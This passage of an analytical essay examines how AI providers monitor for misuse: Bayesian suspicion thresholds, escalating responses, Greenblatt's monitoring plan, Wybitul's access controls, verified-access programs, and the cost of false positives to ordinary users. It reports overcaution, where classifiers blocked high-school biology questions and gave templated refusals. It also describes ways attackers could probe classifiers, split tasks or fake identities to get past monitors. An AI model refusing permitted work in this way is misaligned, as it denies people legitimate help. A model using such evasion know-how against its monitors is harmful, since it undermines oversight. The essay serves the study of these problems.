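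In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a single model wrote every agent's messages and made up the results of its tools. Another model labeled the message where the harm began in each split task. On 40 transcripts that a second labeling model also checked, the two chose the same message 67.5% of the time. Such disagreements affect the timing results because moving the start of the window by one message can turn a success into a failure. Allowing a flag up to four messages early raised success rates by 14 to 27 percentage points but didn't change the monitors' ranking. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the high AUCs as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users.

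Human reviewers don't provide a fixed standard either. In June 2025, OpenAI judged that the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's first account did not show the credible and imminent planning needed to justify telling the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under its revised criteria. A monitor trained on the earlier decisions would have learned not to report such conversations.

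### What a convincing field test would need

A provider could measure how much memory helps detect misuse by running two monitors over the same stored traffic, one with access to each user's history and one without. It would set both thresholds in advance to give the same false positive rate. Neither monitor could affect users' behavior, because both would only read old records. But whatever the provider blocked at the time would still have affected those records.

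As with any test of a suspicion score, the provider would also need malicious users it had identified by other means. Small samples make estimates of recall very uncertain. If a monitor flags 12 of 20 such users, its estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts could reveal attackers nobody had noticed, but it would take a lot of work. If one user in 100,000 is malicious and the monitor catches half of them, reviewers would have to check about 200,000 unflagged accounts to find one missed attacker. They could save effort by checking more of the accounts that scored close to the flagging threshold and adjusting the results for the uneven sampling. This would work poorly if the best-hidden attackers had low scores.

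Testers could add simulated attacks against harmless targets to live traffic without telling the staff who run the monitor. The provider would then know when each attack started and how much help the testers got before the monitor first flagged them. This is the best way to measure how early a monitor detects misuse, provided the testers behave like real attackers.

Measuring false positives requires a large group of users whom the provider has independently confirmed to be benign. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one benign user in 10,000, the provider would have to run it on about 30,000 such users without a false alarm. The group should include penetration testers, biologists and very active users, with a separate rate for each, because a low average could hide a high rate among the people whose work most resembles an attack.

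## What a provider can do in place of widening the spread

A dealer who fears informed traders can widen the spread so that uninformed traders cover the dealer's losses. An AI provider could try to copy this by charging every user more. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious and does $10 million of harm on average. Charging each user $100 more would raise as much money as the attackers destroy, but the harm falls on strangers, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers stop working, and they would get none of that money. Even if the provider compensated them, money can't undo a death, and a biological attack could cost more than all the users together could pay.

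The charge would also drive away more benign users than attackers. An attacker who expects to steal $1 million will pay $100, while a student may leave. If half the benign users left and every attacker stayed, the base rate would roughly double, and so would the charge needed to match the harm.

A contract can direct the charge at misuse more precisely than a wider spread can. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require most customers to promise to cover third parties' claims if anyone uses their access in breach of the rules. A laboratory that trusts its staff expects to pay little under this clause. But the promise is worth no more than the customer's assets, and it doesn't deter an attacker with a false identity.

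### The cost threshold

Without a price to adjust, the provider has to decide when a suspicion is strong enough to act on. Suppose its only response is to close the account, which prevents all the harm a malicious user would do. Let p be the posterior probability that the user is malicious, W the cost of wrongly closing a benign user's account, and M the cost of missing a malicious user. Closing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and leaving it open has an expected cost of p × M. Closing it is therefore better when:

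**p > W/(W + M)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the even odds used in the running example. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. A user who starts at 1 in 100,000 passes it after three flags in a row, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. At the threshold, benign users outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1, so almost all the accounts the provider closes at that point belong to innocent users.

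By this formula, if a provider can't put a limit on M, the threshold falls toward zero and the provider should turn everyone away. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a case close to this. The company launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

Closing accounts is a blunt response at such low probabilities. Suppose a milder response costs a benign user c and prevents a share e of the harm. It beats doing nothing when:

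**odds of malice > c/(e × M)**

For example, sending a user's requests to a weaker model might prevent 80% of the harm and burden a benign user a tenth as much as losing the account. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful closure, this is worthwhile once the odds of malice reach 1 to 80,000, which a user in the running example reaches after a single flag. Closing the account would then prevent only the remaining 20% of the harm and add nine tenths of the original burden, so it becomes worthwhile only at odds of about 1 to 2,200. A user reaches those odds after four flags in a row, compared with the three needed when closure was the only response. Using the weaker model affects more people, but fewer benign users lose their accounts.

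### From closer monitoring to the police

The table lists possible responses in rough order of severity.

| Response | Cost to a benign user | What the provider may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Less privacy | How the user behaves when nothing interrupts them |
| Clarifying question | A little time and annoyance | A stated purpose, possibly invented |
| Less detailed answer | Missing information | Whether the user comes back for exactly the part left out |
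| Weaker model | Poorer help | Whether the user rewords the request to get the stronger model back |
| Delay | Lost time, which matters most in an emergency | Evidence that arrives in the meantime, for example from other accounts |
| Verification | Time, documents and privacy | Who the user is, or that they would rather leave than say |
| Human review | A stranger reads the conversation | An expert's judgment, which can also train the classifier |
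| Suspension | Loss of the service and perhaps of stored work | Little, because the requests stop, though an appeal may add something |
| Referral to police | An investigation | Facts from outside the provider's records |

A provider can easily ask a clarifying question, but the answer is weak evidence if the user risks nothing by lying. OpenAI's biology terms create a risk by treating false information on the application form as a material breach of contract. A provider can also ask for something it can check, such as the name of a supervisor, but the question is then a form of verification.

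Anthropic uses the weaker-model response on a large scale. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August 2026, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, and the retraining reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

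Users can see when the switch happens. This is fairer to an honest user, who can tell why the answer is worse, but it also lets an attacker learn which wording set off the classifier. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models, recognizes this weakness and suggests finding and banning users who keep experimenting. It also suggests a much lower bar for rerouting than for human review. For example, a provider that can afford to have experts read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests might refuse or reroute the most suspicious 2%.

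Greenblatt would delay users who have several requests waiting for review, so that they can't finish an attack while the reviewers catch up. Delay hurts attackers whose opportunity is about to expire, but a hospital's security team responding to a break-in is just as short of time.

Providers sometimes suspend users without determining their intent, which a low cost threshold permits. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* covers biology cases in which Anthropic did this. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* adds that one researcher connected from an unsupported region through rented American infrastructure, using an automatically generated account. Such concealment is itself evidence of malicious intent, but only moderately strong evidence, because people in unsupported countries also hide their location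 for harmless reasons.

Referral to the police needs a higher posterior than the other responses, because an investigation can do an innocent person lasting damage. Referral can also reveal what the answers were for, which a provider doesn't otherwise know, because the police can search a laboratory or interview a suspect. Greenblatt would refer people to the FBI only after human reviewers had found evidence of bioterrorism.

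### Screening

So far the provider has judged users by what they happen to do. In *screening*, the less-informed side offers a choice, and people reveal something about themselves by choosing. Insurers do this when they offer a cheap policy with a large deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and an expensive policy with a small one. Careful drivers tend to take the large deductible because they don't expect to pay it often, so the insurer learns which drivers are careful without asking them.

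Verified access works the same way if verification costs honest users little and malicious users a lot. Suppose wider access is worth $500 to a penetration tester, and proving her identity costs her $50 of time. She will apply. An attacker expects to make $5,000 from the same access, but he would have to buy a stolen identity for $1,000 and accept an extra 5% risk of a prison sentence that he would pay $100,000 to avoid. Verification would cost him $6,000 in all, so he won't apply.

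A flat fee of $6,000 would also keep this attacker out, but it would keep out the tester too. Everyone pays the same fee, so those who remain are the ones willing to pay most, and they may well be criminals. An attacker who expected to gain $50,000 would accept either the fee or the verification. Screening works worst on the people with the most to gain, just as the least profitable trades disappeared first in insider trading.

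How much the provider learns from verification depends on how many honest people apply. If 30% of honest security workers verify themselves and 5% of attackers manage to, verification divides the odds of malice by 6. Staying unverified multiplies the odds by only 95/70, or about 1.4, because most honest workers are unverified too. If 90% of honest workers were verified, staying unverified would multiply the odds by 9.5. So as more honest workers verify, the rest look more suspicious, even if they stay unverified only because they lack the right documents or value their privacy.

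Verification by passport also makes it harder to split a task across many accounts, because a person has only one passport. This benefit doesn't depend on sorting.

### Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt combines most of these responses in a plan for a company whose models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. For biological weapons, it works as follows:

1. The company removes data on dangerous areas of biology from its main model's training, then trains a separate model that includes them.
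2. Anyone who wants the biology model must submit identification such as a passport, and pays perhaps five times the usual price.
3. Several different AI monitors check requests and answers. Some see only part of the text or a paraphrase, so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all.
4. Biologists read the requests that the monitors find most suspicious.
5. If the reviewers find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently and informs the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban.

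The high price pays for the monitoring and encourages people to use the ordinary model when that is good enough. It isn't meant to compensate victims.

The plan tolerates unreliable monitors because an attacker has to get past them many times. Suppose that experts can read only 0.1% of benign requests, and that at this setting the monitors catch each malicious request with a probability of 5%. If an attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of catching at least one of the requests is:

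**1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%**

A catch here means that a request reaches the experts and they recognize it as malicious. In Greenblatt's example, a flag from the monitors has a likelihood ratio of 5/0.1, or 50. If one user in 100,000 is malicious and everyone sends equally many requests, the experts will have the demanding job of picking out each malicious request from about 2,000 innocent ones.

One objection to the calculation is that if 200 people tried, about one would be expected to get through. Greenblatt answers that the company would shut the biology model down or greatly improve its monitoring once the FBI had more than three open investigations arising from it. This rule lets the company learn from the attackers it catches, but it helps only if the company catches someone before any attacker succeeds.

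The 99.4% figure also assumes that each request has an independent 5% chance of being caught. Suppose instead that half the attackers have found a trick that defeats every monitor, while the others face a 10% chance per request. The average is still 5%, but the company catches only about half of the attackers, however many requests they send. Greenblatt would test for this by having teams of biologists and AI specialists try to get 50 varied bioterrorism requests past the system.

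The number of answers an attacker needs matters even more. The chance of catching the attacker falls to 79% with 30 requests and to 23% with five. Greenblatt assumed that a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers, because the models of the time acted more like a patient adviser than an oracle, but acknowledged in a footnote that the argument might depend on this assumption. The assumption looks less secure now, because a better model can put more help into each answer, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

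Greenblatt expected the main model to be capable of cybercrime no matter what the company did, so the company could not confine that ability to a separate, guarded model. The plan therefore tolerates more misuse. If 100,000 malicious requests cause less than $100 million of damage, an average of under $1,000 each, the company can let some through and require identification only when its estimate of the total damage gets too high. Monitoring everyone on the main model would take away much of ordinary users' privacy, and Greenblatt answers that they should not expect requests to powerful models to be private.

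None of these measures works for models whose weights anyone can download, as Greenblatt says. A malicious user with a good enough open model has no reason to go through a provider's identity check.

### Wybitul's access controls

Under Greenblatt's plan, a provider waits for malicious users to reveal themselves. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes asking users for credentials first. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system.

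Under the proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. In biology, basic facts might be open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer as the model produces it and checks whether the user has the required proof. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and explain what is missing. When the classification is uncertain, it can keep a more detailed log and review the answer before releasing it.

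This approach handles split tasks without linking the parts. An attacker who divides a forbidden project into ten innocent-looking questions still needs a certificate for each sensitive one, whichever account it comes from. But some harmful projects consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. The provider then has to demand proof from many ordinary users or leave those parts open to everyone.

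Wybitul argues that the burden of verification would be acceptable in biology. One estimate, based on data about how people use Claude, is that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. An identity check can cost less than $2 per user. But a percentage of all queries doesn't show how the burden would be distributed among users. A virologist might ask questions that require verification in almost every conversation, even if most users never do.

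Wybitul claims that offering verification is a strict improvement for requests that models already refuse, since users can either accept the refusal as before or verify their identity. This is true for honest users, but safety stays the same only if the checks stop nearly every attacker, because anyone who passes them with a false identity gets answers that the model previously refused to give anyone.

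The classification step is also unproven. Wybitul's most original suggestion is to keep each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module within the model. A jailbreak that avoided detection by keeping the module inactive would also deny the attacker the knowledge. Nobody had built such a system when the paper appeared. Providers do have ordinary classifiers, but these can be weaker than the model they monitor. Wybitul also accepts that linking names to requests creates a risk of surveillance, and that some countries don't issue the relevant certificates.

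### Verified access in late 2026

The two largest American providers now run such schemes for computer security. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Checking reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
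| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Identity or business check, and basic account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Red | Up to 75 users, background checks, and evidence such as certifications or a past test report |
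| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, and a detailed review in collaboration with the US government |

Both companies review applicants rather than simply selling this access. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee it, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by Persona, a verification company, and then an assessment by OpenAI. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although Red Team decisions have taken longer because of high demand.

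Approval relaxes the safeguards without removing them. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. At OpenAI, the permissions also depend on the model. At the end of November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra; customers needed Daybreak Red for that. Approved users must also switch on the wider permissions, so an employee's everyday questions still go through the normal safeguards.

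Many of the conditions protect the account itself, because a verified account is more valuable to steal. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for individuals in the scheme. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Both companies prohibit customers from passing access on to their own clients without separate approval, since the provider would then be answering people it had not verified.

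Both schemes combine verification with monitoring. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data, with exceptions for some organizations, and by default has people review automated warnings. It also considers more than the applicant's intentions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, listed the risk that somebody could compel an organization to hand over its access as one reason it might not qualify. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

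OpenAI and Anthropic run separate schemes for biology. OpenAI gives approved institutions wider use of its general models and, since September 2026, has offered its specialized model to eligible organizations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Its general biology terms require a customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to name someone who watches for insider threats. An employer can see what its scientists do in the laboratory, so these reports give OpenAI evidence that no classifier has. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several of its models with looser biology safeguards.

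Models built for hacking have the tightest access restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use it. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start this gives defenders but objects that it favors companies able to afford the compliance work. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers often have no security budget, and attackers will eventually get equally capable models.

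In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidized access, but doesn't promise it to them. Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access. But a maintainer who works alone can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, and so can't get GPT-6 Cyber or Anthropic's permission to develop exploits.

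## What wrong suspicions cost ordinary users

A software maintainer who can't get wider permissions has to use the ordinary service, where the provider's detector screens every user. If 1,000 of that service's 100 million users are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of them and about 100,000 benign users, so fewer than 1% of flagged users are malicious.

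Raising recall would barely change this. If the detector caught all 1,000 attackers, 99% of its flags would still fall on innocent people. For half of its flags to be right at 90% recall, it could flag only about one benign user in 111,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false positive rate likewise limits how effective software that watches computer networks for break-ins can be. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson wrote that a low enough rate may be unattainable in some cases. Ignoring the alarms would make the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on one.

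A provider can also have people check the flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then judge it in context and can dismiss the flag. Suppose such reviewers recognize 90% of the flagged malicious users and wrongly confirm 1% of the benign ones. The provider would then act against 810 malicious users and about 1,000 benign ones, instead of 100,000 benign ones without review. But strangers would have read the conversations of all 100,000 benign users who were flagged.

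These figures are for one round of checks. If the provider repeated the check every month and its mistakes fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 million different people in a year, nearly all of them once. If the mistakes always fell on the same people, it would wrongly flag 100,000 people 12 times each. The second is probably closer to the truth, because a classifier reacts to what people write about, and most people's work doesn't change from month to month.

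### Who gets flagged

A low average false positive rate can hide a very high rate in a small group. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Sørensen quotes an estimate by Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. If they all used the service, a detector that wrongly flagged all of them and nobody else would have a false positive rate of 0.03%, well below the 0.1% in the example.

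Tests of AI models show that these mistakes can be unevenly distributed. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small study, tested Anthropic's model soon after its launch in June 2026 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
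| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. An older Anthropic model answered all 120 questions. The rates are rough because there were only 15 questions per subject (the true rate for high-school biology could be as low as 78%), and they are out of date because Anthropic narrowed the filter in August. Anthropic started with a broad filter because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. So biology students and researchers bore most of the burden of an earlier release for everyone else.

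Some users could not work out what they had done to trigger the classifier. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that it switched him to a weaker model on the first turn of nearly every session, and that "hello" was enough to set it off, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The classifier may have been reacting to other material that the software sent with the greeting, such as files from his work, since the greeting itself can't have been the reason.

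A provider that blocks more requests isn't necessarily better at telling dangerous ones from safe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or one from the most tightly controlled group, which includes bacterial toxins. One model refused 0.1% of the requests and another 94.6%. Grok 4.20, the model that best separated the three levels of risk, ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 separated them much less well than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests.

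The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others, though the estimate is very uncertain. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same reason in similar words, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign that they came from standard templates rather than case-by-case judgment. They also note that a refusal does more harm when an AI agent is working through a long series of steps, because one refusal can end the whole job.

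Security workers have a similar problem. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models from 2024 refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading system logs. They also refused 32.7% of the requests closest in meaning to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. A defender who is refused once is therefore more likely to be refused again while working on the same problem.

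There is much less evidence about other groups. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is restricting details of past mass attacks regardless of the user's reason for asking, so journalists and novelists who write about violence will find ChatGPT less useful whatever their record. OpenAI is also working on stricter weapons limits for anyone its system predicts is under 18, even if that person's chats show no violent intent. An adult the system mistakes for a teenager would face the same limits.

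People who write in a second language may be wrongly suspected because they don't know the respectable term for what they do. Someone who has never heard the phrase "penetration test" may ask how to break into a company's computers. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by asking security workers with different first languages to describe the same task and comparing how often the classifier flags each group.

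Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they send more requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000. Over a year, a person who sends five requests a day has about a 2% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a programmer who sends 500 a day has an 84% chance.

### Bans and appeals

Providers publish few figures on their mistakes. The most useful come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which gives the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and reversed bans. The earlier appeal figures in the table come from No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained bans, which copied them from Anthropic.

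| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is not a false positive rate, because it leaves out everyone who was wrongly banned and didn't appeal, and everyone whose appeal wrongly failed. If the accounts that never appealed included the same share of mistakes as those that did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The real number is probably lower, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and fraudsters can open another account. The figures leave a wide range, from 42,000 to 1.2 million.

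Many of these bans also had nothing to do with suspected malice. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for connecting from unsupported countries, and it doesn't publish a separate number for misuse. The higher success rate of appeals could mean that the company made more mistakes in 2026 or that it got better at correcting them.

A banned user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A person banned for breaking the usage policy can still download their data. OpenAI also accepts appeals. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain about certain moderation decisions and to take some disputes to an outside body, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. None of this helps someone who only gets worse answers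 and doesn't know that a classifier is responsible.

### What a stored history adds to the cost

A mistaken flag from a stateful monitor can affect how it treats a user's later requests, whereas a check that judges each request separately can only refuse that one request. In the running example, it takes about 54 unflagged requests to cancel one flag. The novelist whose questions about a bank robbery set off ten flags in an afternoon would need about 540 unflagged requests to cancel them all, which would take roughly four weeks at 20 a day.

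OpenAI plans a milder version of this. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Limiting the effect to recent chats lets an innocent user recover. A ban lasts longer, and OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. That makes sense for a real attacker, but a wrongly banned user can't easily start again.

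Deleting old conversations reduces the harm to privacy but doesn't always remove the suspicion. A provider could delete the text after 30 days, which is how long Anthropic began keeping customers' data with Fable 5, but keep the running score. Nobody could then check whether the original flags were reasonable. It would be fairer to delete a score together with the evidence for it.

Stored conversations can also reach people other than the provider. Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' accounts 146 times in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the previous six months they made 75 such requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but requests are rising, and each one can expose more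 when the provider keeps a longer history.

Some people will avoid suspicion by not asking. A teenager worried about a friend's threats, or a doctor with a question about a poison, may decide that the answer isn't worth the risk of being flagged. A provider's count of false positives misses this self-censorship because there is no request to flag. It also makes the people who still ask look more suspicious. If half of the innocent people who would have asked a question keep quiet and every attacker still asks it, the question's likelihood ratio doubles.

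Providers have a reason to keep their detectors secret, because attackers can use an explanation to find wording that gets through. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's limits on helping people develop advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It apologized for the decision, calling it "the wrong tradeoff," and then made the limits visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

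So openness may lead to more mistakes, at least at first. It still seems better for honest users, who can try another model or complain if they know they've been blocked. A researcher who didn't know could spend weeks on a problem the model had been instructed not to help with, or publish a misleading comparison of models.

### When a provider should tell the police

The harm wrong suspicions do to users has to be weighed against the harm that follows when a provider doesn't act. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 but had not told the police (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). Several victims and their families have sued the company, and so has the province. The province's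 attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

The case is strong evidence that failing to act can have terrible consequences, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to set the threshold. The detector had worked, and human reviewers decided not to call the police. Nobody can know whether a police visit eight months before the attack would have prevented it. OpenAI hasn't said how many other accounts that looked just as worrying in June 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

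That missing number matters a great deal. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, one of them will commit a mass shooting, and a police visit would prevent half of such attacks. Referring everyone would then lead to about 20,000 investigations for each attack prevented. Some people would accept that many investigations to save eight lives. If the reviewers could narrow the group to 100 people and still include the future attacker, the number would fall to 200 and the decision would be much easier.

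OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to law enforcement. It still refers cases that show an imminent and credible risk to others, but the user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or at most about one user in a million. But OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to charges, so outsiders can't estimate how many were mistaken. It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing those numbers.

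OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plans. In one, police accused a Brazilian farmer of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his young son and attacking officers. He was released in August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. Rijo doesn't report a verdict. If the farmer is guilty, the referral may have saved a child's life, but if he is innocent, it has harmed him far more than losing his account would have.

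Some legal writers want reporting to be compulsory. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) supports such a law but accepts that a police visit can startle an innocent person and escalate into serious harm. It relies on expert screening to make needless visits rarer. It also concedes that the law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge, where there was no clear imminent threat. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist prefers openness about how companies make these decisions (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

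For decades, banks have had to monitor customers' payments for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Most of the automated alerts are false. A bank can face a large fine for missing a launderer but seldom suffers for a needless report, so it has a strong incentive to report weak suspicions. American law also forbids banks from telling customers about these reports, which protects investigations but prevents innocent customers from clearing up mistakes.

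A reporting law for AI companies would create the same incentive unless it also penalized careless reports. AI companies would also have worse information than banks do. A bank has checked its customer's identity and can see money move between accounts, whereas an AI provider often knows only what somebody typed. A typed query is weaker evidence of intent than a transfer, because people type about things they don't intend to do.

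### Do honest users leave first?

In theory, a market can close when wide spreads drive out uninformed traders and leave the dealer facing mostly informed ones. An AI service could follow the same path if friction drove honest users away, since the remaining users would then be more suspicious on average and the provider would add more friction. The effect of departures on the odds that a user is malicious is:

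**new odds = old odds × (share of malicious users who stay)/(share of benign users who stay)**

Across a whole service, the loss of wrongly flagged users would barely change the odds that a user is malicious. If all 100,000 wrongly flagged users left a service with 100 million users, and every malicious user stayed, those odds would rise by 0.1%. Half of all benign users would have to leave to double the odds, and even that would change the running sum by less than a single flag does.

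A spiral is easier to imagine among specialists. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of the benign biologists on a service and half of those leave, so 90% remain. If the provider also catches and bans 90% of the malicious ones, the odds that a remaining biologist is malicious fall to a ninth of their earlier level. The group gets worse only if about nine out of ten banned attackers come back or are replaced by others. A dealer lacks this protection because it can't ban informed traders from an anonymous market. A provider's risk of a spiral therefore depends heavily on how well it keeps banned users out.

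Attackers may even be the first to leave. Campbell and colleagues note that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, while defenders usually have to stay with the tools their employers approve. Whether attackers switch depends largely on how good the models without safeguards are.

The evidence that honest users leave is anecdotal. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains of delays on every turn and plans to go back to Anthropic's Claude. Another user objects that scientists in small laboratories often can't get the enterprise accounts that would give them wider access. Sørensen reports that SpliceCraft, a program for designing the small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, can no longer use a leading model. These complaints show that some users are considering leaving, but not how many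 leave. A researcher who switches between OpenAI and Anthropic may well meet the same problem again.

If users who are often wrongly flagged leave, a provider could easily conclude that its detector has improved. Suppose specialists make up 1% of the 100 million users but receive half of the 100,000 wrong flags. If half the specialists left, the number of wrong flags would fall to about 75,000, and the share of flagged users who are malicious would rise from 0.9% to 1.2%, with no change to the detector. The provider could check for this by comparing how long wrongly flagged users stay with how long similar unflagged users stay. No provider appears to have published such a comparison.

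### The case that history protects the innocent

Providers can reply that memory also helps users. A question about disabling an alarm looks less suspicious after 200 pages of a crime novel, as does a request for exploit code after months of repairing the same company's software. Because automated systems can miss intent and nuance, OpenAI tells its reviewers to consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. Campbell and colleagues, who criticize excessive refusals, also recommend using more of the conversation.

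In the running sum, a benign user's first 1,000 requests divide the odds of malice by about 10,000 on average. After a later flag, those odds are still thousands of times lower than for someone who has just opened an account. A provider that kept no history would have to treat the two users alike.

An innocent history deserves more credit the harder it is to fake. An attacker can have software ask 1,000 questions about recipes for very little money, or buy an old account. Months of consistent work on a real project are much harder to imitate, so they should count for more. In the student competition, when Campbell and colleagues removed statements of authorization from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Ease of faking may explain this too, since anyone can type such a statement and the models seem to have learned to treat it as a warning sign.

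Remembering a user's earlier conversations can help honest users only if the provider lets that history lower suspicion as well as raise it. A buffer that keeps only a user's 30 most suspicious requests can't lower it. Many of the providers' public arguments for longer histories are about catching attackers rather than avoiding refusals. Providers could test whether longer histories reduce refusals by running their classifiers on the stored requests of confirmed biologists and penetration testers, with and without the earlier conversations, and publishing both refusal rates.
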